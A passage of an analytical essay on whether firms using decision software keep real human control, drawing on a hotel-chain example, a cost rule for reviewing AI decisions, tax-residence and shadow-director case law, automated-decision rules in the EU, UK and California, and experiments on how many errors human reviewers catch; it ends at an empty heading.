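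They also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss can reverse the decision afterwards, at a cost. She will reverse it only if she discovers that the loss is larger than that cost. The hotel chain worked this way once its software's prices took effect unless a manager objected. Each further task the chain hands over to the software makes a reversal more expensive, because rotas and linen orders already depend on the prices.

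### When a check pays for itself

Managers usually have to decide something simpler than how hard to study the options, namely whether to check a certain kind of decision at all. A rough break-even rule follows from what a check can do. It can catch an error, and it can also lead someone to overrule a decision that was right. Checking pays if

*p*·*c*·*L* > *r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M*

where *p* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from an error, *r* is the cost of one review, *f* is the share of good decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrules, and *M* is the loss each time she does.

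Suppose that a wrong room price costs a hotel $100 and a review costs $2 of the manager's time. She catches half of the errors, but she also overrules 5 per cent of the good prices, at a cost of $20 each. The review then pays if the software gets more than about 6 per cent of its prices wrong. At an error rate of 8 per cent the manager should keep checking. If the supplier improves the software and the rate falls to 4 per cent, she should stop, although the software still makes one mistake in every 25 prices. The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

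| Change to the example | Review pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| A review costs $0.20 instead of $2 | 2.4% |
| An error costs $1,000 instead of $100 | 0.6% |
| The manager catches a tenth of the errors instead of half | 27% |

The last row may be the most important. Someone who has just approved fifty correct prices is unlikely to study the next one closely, so better software can lower *c* as well as *p*. It takes experiments to find out how many errors people catch, and a firm that assumes, without testing, that they catch half may be paying for a check that does almost nothing.

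This also means that a firm is often right to stop checking. Many reviews waste a skilled person's time, and a hotel group that drops them can let the manager spend that time with guests. But the rule counts only losses the firm can see, and Christiano's point about measurement applies here. An empty room shows up in the accounts the next morning, while a regular guest who feels cheated by the price and books elsewhere next summer may never show up as an error. *L* is then too low, and the firm stops checking too soon by its own standards.

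### Rare disasters and shared mistakes

An average can hide rare, expensive errors that make checking worthwhile. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong and each error costs $100, the check saves 50 cents per decision and costs $2.99, including the cost of wrongful overrides, so the manager should stop checking. But suppose one error in a thousand costs $1 million, for instance because the software sells a whole summer to tour operators at a fraction of the right price. The average loss per error rises to about $1,100, the check saves $5.50 per decision, and the manager should keep checking.

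In most years, competition would favour a chain that stopped checking the machine's decisions over one that kept checking, even though rare disasters make stopping a mistake. A chain that makes 20,000 such decisions a year will meet a million-dollar error about once in five years. If it stops checking, it saves about $50,000 a year, and roughly four years out of five go by without a disaster. In those years its costs are lower than its rivals', its managers earn their bonuses, and anyone comparing the two chains would advise the careful one to copy it.

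Stopping the checks can be in some owners' interest. Shareholders of a limited company can lose no more than the company is worth. If it is worth $200,000, the million-dollar error costs them only that much, and the rest falls on lenders, suppliers and guests. The shareholders' average loss per error is then about $300, so checking pays for them only above an error rate of 2 per cent. At 1 per cent they gain by stopping, while everyone else would want them to continue.

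Firms can protect themselves cheaply by copying the hotel-pricing companies that ask for a person's approval only when a price falls outside a set range. This works because a wildly wrong price is easier to spot than a slightly wrong one. Reviewing only the odd cases costs much less than reviewing everything and keeps most of the protection against disasters that look odd, but it won't catch a ruinous plan that looks ordinary.

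Another problem arises when many firms use the same model. If every hotel in a town uses one system to set prices and it misses the cancellation of a big conference, every hotel will be too expensive that week. None of them will lose guests to the others, and a manager who compares her prices with her neighbours' will find nothing wrong. *Scaling sameness*, a paper on AI agents by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, says that shared failures can be impossible to tell from genuine agreement, because every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence. A firm would have the same problem if it replaced its human reviewers with a second AI built on the same model as the first.

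In principle, a firm that still checks should profit when the system misleads its rivals. If the system set hotel prices too high, the one hotel whose manager reads the local paper would cut its prices and fill its rooms while the others stood empty. This incentive to check gets stronger as more rivals stop. But the manager needs information that doesn't come from the system, and checking pays off only in the weeks when the system is wrong. A firm with impatient investors may not last long enough to benefit.

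### Courts and customers

A law that required every firm to check certain decisions would remove the advantage of not checking. Liability works more gradually, by adding damages to what a firm loses from an error. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI now operates in something close to a regulatory vacuum compared with human labour. That is fair for room prices and linen orders, but it goes too far for some uses, since the European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems.

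How well a legal duty protects human control depends on what a firm must do to satisfy it. In a 2025 article on firms run entirely by AI, BCG notes that no jurisdiction recognises an AI as a legal person, so an AI can't head a company, sign binding documents or take on fiduciary duties. BCG therefore expects human founders to set the mission and carry the legal responsibility for the foreseeable future. This guarantees that every firm has a human signature, but signing takes a few seconds and a proper check can take days. If a court or regulator accepts the signature alone, competition will favour firms that provide nothing more, and the law will have preserved people's formal authority without protecting their real authority.

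Customers might pay for human judgement directly. BCG suggests that "human-made" could become a selling point, as "locally produced" is now, and that people may want a human in therapy, health care and education. It also doubts that a new insurer without employees could easily persuade anyone that it would honour its policies. All of this is plausible, but these customers mostly pay for people they can meet or whose work they can see. A guest who chooses a hotel for its kind receptionist doesn't know who priced the room or drafted the yearly plan. Her choice helps keep the receptionist in work, but it doesn't affect whether the board reads what it signs. An insurer's customers might care more, because they can ask whether a person will decide their claim, and some would probably pay extra for that.

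### How fast a careless rival wins

BCG's article opens with an imagined scenario in which an insurance executive learns one morning that a rival with no employees has gone into business. The rival charges half the usual premium and settles claims in minutes. Its arrival sends the share price of the executive's company down within hours. BCG says that no true AI-only firm exists and that it doesn't know whether one will in five years or in fifteen. BCG is a consultancy writing for executives who might hire it, and its first piece of advice is that they should rebuild their companies around AI.

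One advantage BCG expects of an AI-only firm is that the whole network of agents would carry out any change the chief executive decided on, at once and without resistance. In an ordinary company, some of that resistance is inertia and office politics, and removing it would save money. But an AI-only firm would also have no employees who could obstruct a reckless plan.

The history of ordinary competition suggests that such rivals win slowly, if at all. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reviews research on productivity differences between businesses in the same industry. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th, and such gaps tend to last. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen's *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007)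 scores the management of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, yet many badly managed ones were still in business. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and where a family had handed the company down to the eldest son.

The cost of checking is small compared with gaps like these. Suppose the forty hotels together take in $100 million a year, and managers check ten decisions a day in each hotel at $3 each, including the cost of wrongful overrides. That comes to $438,000 a year, less than half of 1 per cent of sales. Firms survive for decades with far greater waste. A family that owns all the shares also has no outside investors to complain, so it could keep its reviewers for a generation if it wanted to.

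I don't think this protects the careful firm in every industry. Where customers pay for speed, as in securities trading, a human check on each decision would lose the trade, and firms that insisted on one would soon fail. The evidence on slow selection also comes from manufacturing, before software could make many of a firm's decisions. And managers can drop the checks years before any rival forces them to, either to save money or because they expect competition. If the chain makes a profit of $5 million, $438,000 is almost 9 per cent of it. A finance director looking for savings will notice that, and she may have read BCG's article too.

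Critch's essay itself cites work on safety standards which found that competition has produced races to the top and the middle as well as to the bottom, and that its effects are likely to vary by industry. The four-step argument is therefore best read as a claim about particular kinds of decisions in particular markets.

### Room prices and yearly plans

The break-even rule gives different results for the hotel chain's many small decisions and its few large ones. The chain sets room prices often and loses little when one is wrong, so a modest improvement in the software makes checking them a waste of money. A bad yearly plan, however, might cost $10 million. If the software drafts a bad plan one year in a hundred and the directors would catch half of those, their review is worth $50,000 a year. Two days of their time and an outside adviser might cost $20,000. Leaving aside objections to good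 plans, the review pays for itself as long as the directors would catch more than one bad plan in five.

Competition gives the chain little reason to stop checking the decision that matters most to whether people run it. The main weakness of the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues is that they treat oversight as a single thing that a firm either keeps or gives up.

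The weakness isn't fatal, because to catch a bad plan the directors rely on managers who know what a room should cost in March, how many cleaners a full hotel needs and which supplier will deliver late. Managers learn these things by making the smaller decisions. If they stop pricing rooms and writing rotas because that makes business sense, they gradually lose this knowledge, and new managers never acquire it. Suppose that after ten years the board would catch only one bad plan in twenty. Its review would then be worth $5,000 a year and still cost $20,000, so the directors would save money by signing the plan unread.

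The chain could prevent this fairly cheaply. If five managers each spent a day a month setting prices and rotas by hand, at $200 a day, it would cost $12,000 a year and keep the review of the plan useful. But somebody has to weigh that cost against the loss of a useful review. The pricing department's budget would show no earnings from those sixty days, so a department head under pressure to save money would cut them first.

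## How courts and regulators tell a decision from a signature

Minutes record that the board approved a plan whether the directors argued over it for a day or signed it unread. For more than a century, judges have had to work out which happened, mostly in tax cases. A company registered abroad may still owe tax in Britain or Australia if its "central management and control" is in that country. Businesses therefore set up boards in Jersey, Samoa or Amsterdam, the tax authorities object that those boards decide nothing, and a judge has to determine who makes the decisions.

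### Where a company keeps house

The leading case is *De Beers Consolidated Mines v Howe* (1906), which went to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. De Beers had its head office, general meetings, mines and diamond sales in South Africa. But most of its directors and life governors lived in England, and at board meetings in London they negotiated the diamond contracts, set policy for the mines and decided what to do with the profits. Lord Loreburn compared the company to a person. It "cannot eat or sleep, but it can keep house and do business", so a judge should look for where it really keeps house. He treated this as a question of fact that depends on how the business runs, not on its rules. De Beers lost because the London meetings controlled nearly everything important except the details of mining.

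Loreburn cared about who was using power over the company, whether or not they had a right to it, while under Means's test control belongs to whoever can pick the board.

In *Unit Construction v Bullock* (1960), the House of Lords applied the rule to boards that had let others run their companies. Three companies registered in Kenya had boards of directors there, but the parent company's board in London dictated all their trading policy. Some of the Kenyan directors couldn't see all their companies' documents, and the boards' minutes recorded mostly formalities. Nothing in the companies' constitutions allowed the parent's board to run them. The Lords still held that the companies resided in London, because residence depended on where they were actually managed, not where they should have been.

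### A signature that counted

The case is harder when the directors meet and sign, but someone else wrote everything they signed. This happened in *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (Court of Appeal, 2006), which tax lawyers call *Wood v Holden*.

Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell their chain of greeting-card shops, and their accountants, Price Waterhouse, designed a scheme to reduce the capital gains tax. A Dutch company called Eulalia would buy almost half the shares in July 1996 and sell them to the real buyer in October. The scheme would work only if Eulalia was resident outside the United Kingdom. Its sole managing director was a trust company owned by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Price Waterhouse drafted the purchase agreement, which set the price at £23.7 million, and two representatives of the trust company signed it. There was no evidence that ABN AMRO had thought about the price. Three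 months later Eulalia sold the shares for £30.8 million, and the British tax authority billed the Woods about £12.3 million.

The special commissioners, who heard tax appeals at the time, found against the Woods. They reasoned that neither signing a document nor the mental process just before signing is management. Directors, they said, have to make an effective decision, which requires "some minimum level of information". This reasoning is persuasive if control requires the ability to judge.

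The High Court reversed them, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal. Lord Justice Chadwick distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates. He reasoned that the ABN AMRO representatives had signed, so they must have decided to sign, and there was no evidence that Price Waterhouse had dictated anything. He also thought it unlikely that a major bank would take orders from a client's accountants. In his view, a poorly informed decision is still a decision, even if the director who made it breached a duty to the company. Sir Christopher Staughton added that ABN AMRO may have had every incentive to go ahead, but had the right and the power to refuse.

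The test is easy to pass. The High Court judge accepted that directors who sign "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are" would be in a different position. But a hotel board that leafs through the software's yearly plan, discusses it for five minutes and signs would probably pass, even if no director could have spotted a mistake.

The case is a weak guide to a business like the hotel chain for two reasons. Eulalia had very little to manage, because it had only two decisions to make, to buy the shares and to sell them. The terms were also plainly acceptable to it. It bought from its own parent with an interest-free loan, and when the outside buyer appeared, the commissioners remarked that to a considerable extent the decision "made itself". Approving an obviously good proposal doesn't show what the approver would have done with a bad one.

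### Signatures that did not count

In the First-tier Tribunal's *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009), the documents also suggested that a director in the Netherlands was in charge. Dieter Bock, a German businessman, bought a dormant Dutch company in 1992 and used it to acquire a large stake in Lonrho, a British conglomerate that he soon went to London to run. The Dutch company's original director, Johannes Trapman, stayed on unpaid. Bock negotiated the loans without Trapman. Trapman signed the accounts, the minutes of an important board meeting in Zurich, and the 1996 option agreement that led to the sale of the Lonrho shares. Bock had resigned as a director by the time of the sale, so only Trapman could legally act for the company.

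The tribunal held that the company was resident in the United Kingdom throughout. According to Ross Martin's *Ex director control shifts corporate residency*, a note on the case for tax advisers, it found that Bock's activities were the real top-level management, while Trapman signed documents when told to and dealt with routine matters such as the accounts. ABN AMRO's representatives, by contrast, had been free to turn down the papers they signed. The outcome didn't change when Bock gave up his seat on the board, because his control had never come from his formal role.

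The High Court of Australia gives the fullest discussion in *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016). Vanda Gould, who lived in New South Wales, made profits on the Australian stock exchange through companies registered in Britain, the Bahamas and Samoa. The director of the British and Bahamian companies, Peter Borgas, lived in Switzerland and swore that he made all their commercial judgements there. The trial judge disbelieved him and found that nothing happened in Switzerland "but the generation of pieces of paper". In Samoa, employees of a company that supplied directors for hire documented exactly what Gould told them to do. They knew nothing about the borrowers or the people whose money they were lending.

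The companies' lawyers made a strong case for treating a signature as a decision. They argued that Borgas's decision was critical every time, because no transaction could go ahead until he decided to give effect to Gould's wishes, and Gould had no legal right to compel him. They also argued that if courts started looking into directors' states of mind, nobody could be sure where a company owed tax. The Samoan company added that its deals were so clearly profitable that its directors didn't need to think about them.

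The High Court rejected all of this. A company ordinarily resides where its board meets, because boards ordinarily make the main decisions, but this doesn't hold when the board acts as a "puppet or cypher". The court decided the case on the finding that the directors took no part in the decisions and exercised no judgement. It added that perfect paperwork wouldn't have changed the result. An outsider can take over a company's decisions just as fully when its board meets only for show as when it never meets.

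The court illustrated real approval with an Australian case from the 1970s, *Esquire Nominees*. A trust company on Norfolk Island followed a tax scheme that accountants in Australia had worked out in every detail. Its directors did everything the accountants advised, yet the judge held that they managed the company, because they had accepted that the scheme was in the beneficiaries' interests. He believed they would have refused if the accountants had told them to do something improper or unwise.

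A board can approve everything for years and still be in control if it would have refused a bad instruction. This test is very close to influence on outcomes. The judge in *Esquire Nominees* had to infer that the directors would have refused, because nobody had ever given them a bad instruction. A family that owns hotels could test its directors directly by slipping a bad plan into the board papers and seeing whether they sent it back.

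Gould's directors were easy to classify because they were pretending. The directors in the Court of Appeal's *Development Securities v HMRC* (2020) are more like an ordinary board that has lost the habit of judging. Three Jersey subsidiaries of a British property group entered into transactions that made no commercial sense for them but formed part of the group's tax plan. Simmons & Simmons' *Central management and control and SPVs* (2020), a law firm's note on the ruling, explains that the directors did not act mindlessly, since they checked that the transactions were legal. The court nevertheless upheld a finding that they had followed their parent's instructions, because checking that a transaction is legal is not the same as considering whether to enter into it. If the hotel directors signed the software's plan after asking their lawyer only whether it was legal, they would be in much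 the same position.

### How well judges can tell

The Australian judges thought there was "little which is uncertain" about the difference between a board that makes independent judgements and one that rubber-stamps. They pointed out that directors already have a legal duty to inform themselves and act in the company's interests, and that courts regularly decide whether directors have met that duty.

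British experience suggests that this is too confident, at least for cases in the middle. In *Wood v Holden*, the commissioners and the judges reached opposite conclusions from undisputed basic facts. In *Development Securities*, the first tribunal found the subsidiaries resident in the United Kingdom, the next one disagreed, and the Court of Appeal reinstated the original finding. Ross Martin's *Jersey SPV managed and controlled by UK parent* reports that one of the appeal judges still shared the company's concern that the first tribunal had departed significantly from earlier cases. Murray, in *Degree of Influence*, argues that *Wood v Holden* was wrongly decided. The Australian court said that if *Wood v Holden* meant that a board need not actively consider its company's interests, nobody should follow it.

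The method is also slow. The Laerstate tribunal heard evidence in 2009 about events from 1992 to 1996, and by then Trapman was too ill to testify in person. Judges reconstruct decisions from faxes, minutes and witnesses' memories. Software might make part of this easier by logging what it proposed, when a director opened the file and what she changed, though the log wouldn't show whether she thought about the proposal.

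A greater difficulty is that the tax cases depend on finding another decision-maker. Where judges decided that the board wasn't in charge, they could name the people who were: Gould in New South Wales, Bock in London, the parent company's directors. Chadwick defined an "outsider" as a person who takes no part in the board's formal process. If the hotel directors sign whatever the software drafts, there may be no such person making the decisions. A judge who asked where control "abides" could find only the data centre where the software runs. She might then fall back on the directors, since somebody has to be managing the company, and the company would count as human-run.

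### Can software be a shadow director?

Under section 251 of the UK Companies Act 2006, a person who does not sit on a company's board is a *shadow director* if the directors are accustomed to following that person's directions or instructions. A shadow director can owe duties to the company and can be personally liable if it collapses. The definition excludes people, such as accountants and lawyers, whose advice the directors follow only because they give it in a professional capacity.

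The shadow director test covers more people than the tax test does. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, reported in 2001, the Court of Appeal held that "directions or instructions" can include advice, and that the board need not have surrendered its own judgement. The purpose was to identify people with real influence over a company's affairs. So a company can have a shadow director even if its board has the right to refuse and sometimes uses it. This makes the test a better starting point for finding real authority than *Wood v Holden*, where the court found that ABN AMRO managed Eulalia because it could have said no.

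The hotel board is "accustomed to act" on what its software produces, but section 251 applies to a person, and in law software isn't one. The supplier could qualify, since a company counts as a legal person, but it would be hard to show that the supplier gave any directions. It sold the chain a program that worked out the yearly plan from the chain's own bookings and costs, and the supplier's staff have probably never seen the plan. A claim would be stronger if the supplier had tuned the program to serve its own interests, as the supplier of the nine hotels seems to have done when it exaggerated the price changes it recommended. Even then, the influence would have to extend beyond room prices to the board's decisions more generally, and the supplier would say that it was giving professional advice. Courts don't appear to have settled the point.

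Section 251 could more easily apply to a person who uses software to run the company. Suppose a cousin who isn't a director writes the aims and limits that the planning software works to, and the board approves every plan the software drafts. The cousin directs the company much as Gould did, with a program in place of Borgas. If no such person exists, section 251 applies to no one.

### Rules on automated decisions

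Data-protection law focuses on the person a decision affects, such as someone refused a bank loan. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produced.

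The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of that problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman credit after receiving her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave only general information and said it merely advised its customers, who made the decisions themselves. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time.

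The judges in the SCHUFA case held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, borrowers would face a gap in legal protection, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, claimed to have decided nothing. The ruling depended on what banks did when they got the score, regardless of their right to ignore it. A tax judge who reasoned this way in *Wood v Holden* might have found that Price Waterhouse made the decision for Eulalia.

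This test comes closer than the others to counting how often people let a machine's recommendation stand. The weakness of any such count is that lenders who study every file may still follow an accurate score 98 per cent of the time. Nobody has fixed how much reliance counts as "strong" either. But the ruling covers the supplier of the recommendation more easily than section 251 does, because nobody has to show that the supplier gave instructions.

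The United Kingdom has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations stating that certain cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change in practice without a new Act. The Act also loosened the limits on solely automated decisions. A firm may now take most serious decisions about people by machine, provided it tells them, lets them put their side and contest the outcome, and gives them access to a human being. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

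The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had described the term in guidance on AI and data protection written under the older rules. Under that guidance, reviewers must do more than routinely apply a recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it up and consider other factors.

California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules for them. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which it does if a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

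- She knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A person must meet all three criteria, so the definition excludes several people who would meet one alone. The hotel manager with 600 price changes a day fails because she can't interpret what she sees. Her expert colleague, who approves prices unread, fails because she doesn't analyse them. A clerk who studies every case but can't change any of them also fails. Under *Wood v Holden*, the expert would probably have made a decision, because she knew what she was signing.

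A reviewer can meet all three conditions without ever changing an outcome. The technology may be good, or she may have come to trust it too much, and the definition gives no way to tell which. The rules also stop applying to a decision if the firm can show human involvement, which gives it a reason to have reviewers do just enough analysis to qualify. An inspector who checked the firm's training records and job descriptions would learn about the first and third conditions but almost nothing about the second.

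### A human being on the board

Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every British company to have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human being rather than another company. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires every director to be a natural person.

A case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2010, before section 155 had much effect, shows the problem that such rules address. According to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, a Mr Holland was behind 42 companies whose director was itself a company, and he was a director of that company. The 42 companies had paid dividends that they couldn't lawfully afford, and the tax authority argued that Holland was in fact their director. The court disagreed by three votes to two, so having a company as the director shielded him from liability. Lord Hope reasoned that Holland had only carried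 out his duties as a director of the corporate director.

Section 155 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. She owes the company duties, including a duty to exercise independent judgement, and can be disqualified or sued. But a director who has software draft every resolution and signs each one still satisfies section 155, although she may be in breach of her duty. In Delaware, directors can defend themselves by showing that they relied in good faith on officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The statute describes these as persons, so a board that relied directly on software might not have that defence. It would have a better claim if it relied on a manager who had read the software's output. This gives firms some reason to keep a person between the software and the board, even if that person passes everything on.

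*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would openly run. Its main concern is accountability. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a court may be unable to tell which of them caused a harm or whom they were working for. Each A-corp would have an identifiable human owner and a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI "manager", which could pass limited permissions to other agents. No action would legally belong to the company without the certificate. If something went wrong, the certificate would identify the owner, who could be liable if she could reasonably have prevented it.

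An A-corp would hold its own money and computing power, and Arbel and colleagues expect this to discipline the AI systems in charge. Those systems would avoid fines to save resources for their goals, and they would share control only with agents that have the same goals. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money and disappear. This argument relies heavily on competition to eliminate bad governance, which has happened slowly among ordinary manufacturers. It also assumes that the AI systems plan ahead and respond to penalties, which would have to be shown for each new generation.

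In the terms used for the hotel chain, an A-corp is a human-owned firm that openly isn't human-run. If the law required such firms to register, anybody could look them up. But the family's chain would still have a board of people, so nothing in its form would mark it as an A-corp, and its directors would be unlikely to admit voluntarily that they no longer decide anything. Arbel and colleagues themselves think voluntary adoption would be insufficient.

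In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that owners delegate to managers because managers can respond to events nobody foresaw, such as a fall in prices or a rumour about a supplier. When software can compute the right response, that flexibility is worth less, and owners could put routine parts of a business into separate companies that run on detailed instructions in their founding documents. The people left in charge would act more like trustees, who look after property, than like directors, who use business judgement. Fagan's example is an automated newsletter that collects articles, sends them out and takes payments without anyone's help. He writes that no company has yet eliminated managerial discretion.

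If the record of who owned the newsletter went missing, it would go on publishing and taking payments. Fagan proposes that the law give it to whoever first takes control of it, with a bounty if nobody wants to. Both proposals would keep a human owner, but that owner would not have to be in charge.

### The tests against the five criteria

Each legal test picks out some of the criteria for control and ignores others:

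| Test | Power to overrule | Ability to judge | Influence on outcomes | Aims and options | Ability to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax residence, *Wood v Holden* | Required | Hardly: ill-informed decisions count | Enough that nobody dictates | Outsiders may frame the choice | Ignored |
| Tax residence, *Bywater* | Required in fact, not just on paper | Directors must actively consider the company's interests | Central: would they have refused a bad instruction? | Outsiders may frame the choice | Ignored |
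| Shadow director, section 251 | Board may still have it | Ignored | Central: whom does the board usually follow? | Covered if a person directs them | Ignored |
| EU rule after SCHUFA | Not enough by itself | Ignored | Central: does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Ignored | Ignored |
| UK regulator's guidance | Required | Required | Reviewer must be able to affect the result | Ignored | Ignored |
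| California's three conditions | Required | Required, and the reviewer must use it | Not required | Ignored | Ignored |
| Natural-person director | Gives a person the formal right | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

None of them considers whether a firm could still operate without its software. A judge ruling on one year's tax or one refused loan doesn't need to know that. Almost none considers who chose the firm's aims. A reviewer in California can analyse every application carefully under a scoring rule that nobody in her firm chose, and an Australian board can adopt a scheme designed entirely by its accountants.

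A firm could also be covered by none of these tests. The data-protection rules cover decisions about individuals, so they might apply to how the hotel chain's software hires staff, but not to the price of a room or the closure of four hotels. The tax cases look at how a whole company is run, but only because two places claim the right to tax it. If the family, its directors and its hotels are all in one country, the tax authority collects the same amount whether the directors study the yearly plan or sign it unread. It has no reason to take them to court, so no judge will examine how they made the decision.

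## Experiments and field studies of people who can overrule a recommendation

Unlike a judge, who has to reconstruct a decision from minutes and memories, a researcher can set one up in advance by giving people documents with planted mistakes, letting them change anything, and counting the mistakes they miss.

### How many errors a reviewer catches

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on managers in finance and human resources. Each manager had 20 minutes to check five drafts, which were budgets in finance and job descriptions in human resources. Managers in the same field saw the same drafts with the same errors, but were randomly given one of three introductions. Some read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation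 chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee in the same position.

Of the 1,261 managers who answered an opening survey, 857 came back for the experiment and 813 of those passed an attention check. Nearly two thirds of the managers were directors, vice-presidents or executives. Those who believed they had used an AI tool found 41 per cent of the errors on average, and about three in ten of the things they flagged were not errors. Those who believed that a person had written the drafts did no better. The experiment directly measured the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which the break-even rule for checking depends on. But the managers had only four minutes per document, and the researchers chose how hard the errors were to spot, so a hotel board with two days to read a plan might do much better.

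Across the whole sample, calling the software an employee made no detectable difference. It did make a difference among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, as 23 per cent of those surveyed said theirs did. These managers caught about 30 per cent of the errors when they believed ALEX-3 had written the drafts, against 37 per cent when they believed they had used a tool. (The 16 per cent drop that Wiles and colleagues report refers to a score that combines errors caught with false alarms.) When they believed ALEX-3 had written the drafts, they also took about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and gave the AI system about 8 points more. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reports that one participant's colleagues habitually blamed mistakes on an AI system named Kevin.

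The same managers were more likely to ask for a second reviewer, 72 per cent against 50. Wiles and colleagues count this as part of weaker oversight, which is arguable, because their experiment rewarded managers who asked for help after catching fewer than half the errors and penalised those who asked after catching more. Managers in this group caught well under half on average, so asking was often right, and they also did better on the study's own measure of whether managers asked when they should have. Checking less and passing the file to a colleague is reasonable if the colleague reads it. But 98 per cent of the managers who thought they had used a tool wanted a second review when it cost them nothing, so a firm that makes it easy to pass documents along could have several people sign a budget that none of them has studied.

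The result for firms with AI on their organization charts is provisional. The paper is a draft marked preliminary, and three of its four researchers work for BCG's research institute. If such firms made up the same share of the final sample as of the survey, only about sixty of their managers saw each version of the introduction. The researchers also couldn't choose which firms put AI on their charts. They found that company size, being in the technology industry and managers' own use of AI didn't explain the pattern, but firms that list software as staff may differ in other ways.

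### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss studies the options less as her subordinate gets better at finding good ones. Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, some years before the ALEX-3 experiment. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applicants one at a time and judged whether their mathematics was good enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' numeracy, so he knew the right answers.

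He randomly gave each recruiter no AI, one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, or one that was nearly always right, and he told them how accurate it was. The last 32 applicants counted towards the results. After he excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics, the averages were these:

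| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI nearly always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds spent per applicant | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

In this study, recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long on each applicant as those with no AI, although people often summarise it as showing that good AI makes reviewers lazy. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50 per cent longer. This difference in effort between the two AI groups is large and unlikely to be chance, but they differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance. The group with the weaker AI did better only on a score that also counted how confident recruiters were, and that difference was borderline statistically significant.

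Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the table. The better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time on its own, but the recruiters who had it were right 74 per cent of the time, so he would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also suspects that the difference in accuracy between the two groups wouldn't replicate, partly because Dell'Acqua described the two AIs in different words ("very pleased" versus "pleased") as well as with different numbers.

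The averages allow a rough calculation of where the recruiters with the better AI went wrong. Out of 100 applicants, that AI judged 85 correctly and 15 wrongly. The recruiters followed it 74 per cent of the time and were right 74 per cent of the time, so they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct answers. They fixed about half of the AI's errors but introduced more than twice as many as they fixed. These figures are approximate at best, because the same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters corrected nearly all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72 per cent of the time on their own.

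Dell'Acqua concluded that a firm may do best with a worse AI that keeps its people alert. He expected this because, in his mathematical model, a person makes an effort only when the machine's signal leaves her in doubt. She checks everything if the machine is useless and doesn't need to check if it is perfect. In between, she skips the cases where the signal looks clear, and the signal is wrong in some of them, so a better machine can lead to worse decisions. This result relies on the assumption that a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer. He thought that the tension between the machine's quality and human effort would remain under a more realistic assumption. But his recruiters were less accurate on their own than either of the imperfect AIs, and when that is so, getting the reviewer to make an effort can't be expected to help much.

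With the nearly perfect AI, recruiters who said they had considerable experience in hiring gained 11 percentage points over those with no AI, while less experienced recruiters gained 17. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves. The hotel manager with twenty years in the trade, who seemed the best person to check the software's prices, might have the same weakness.

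### When a person and a machine do worse together

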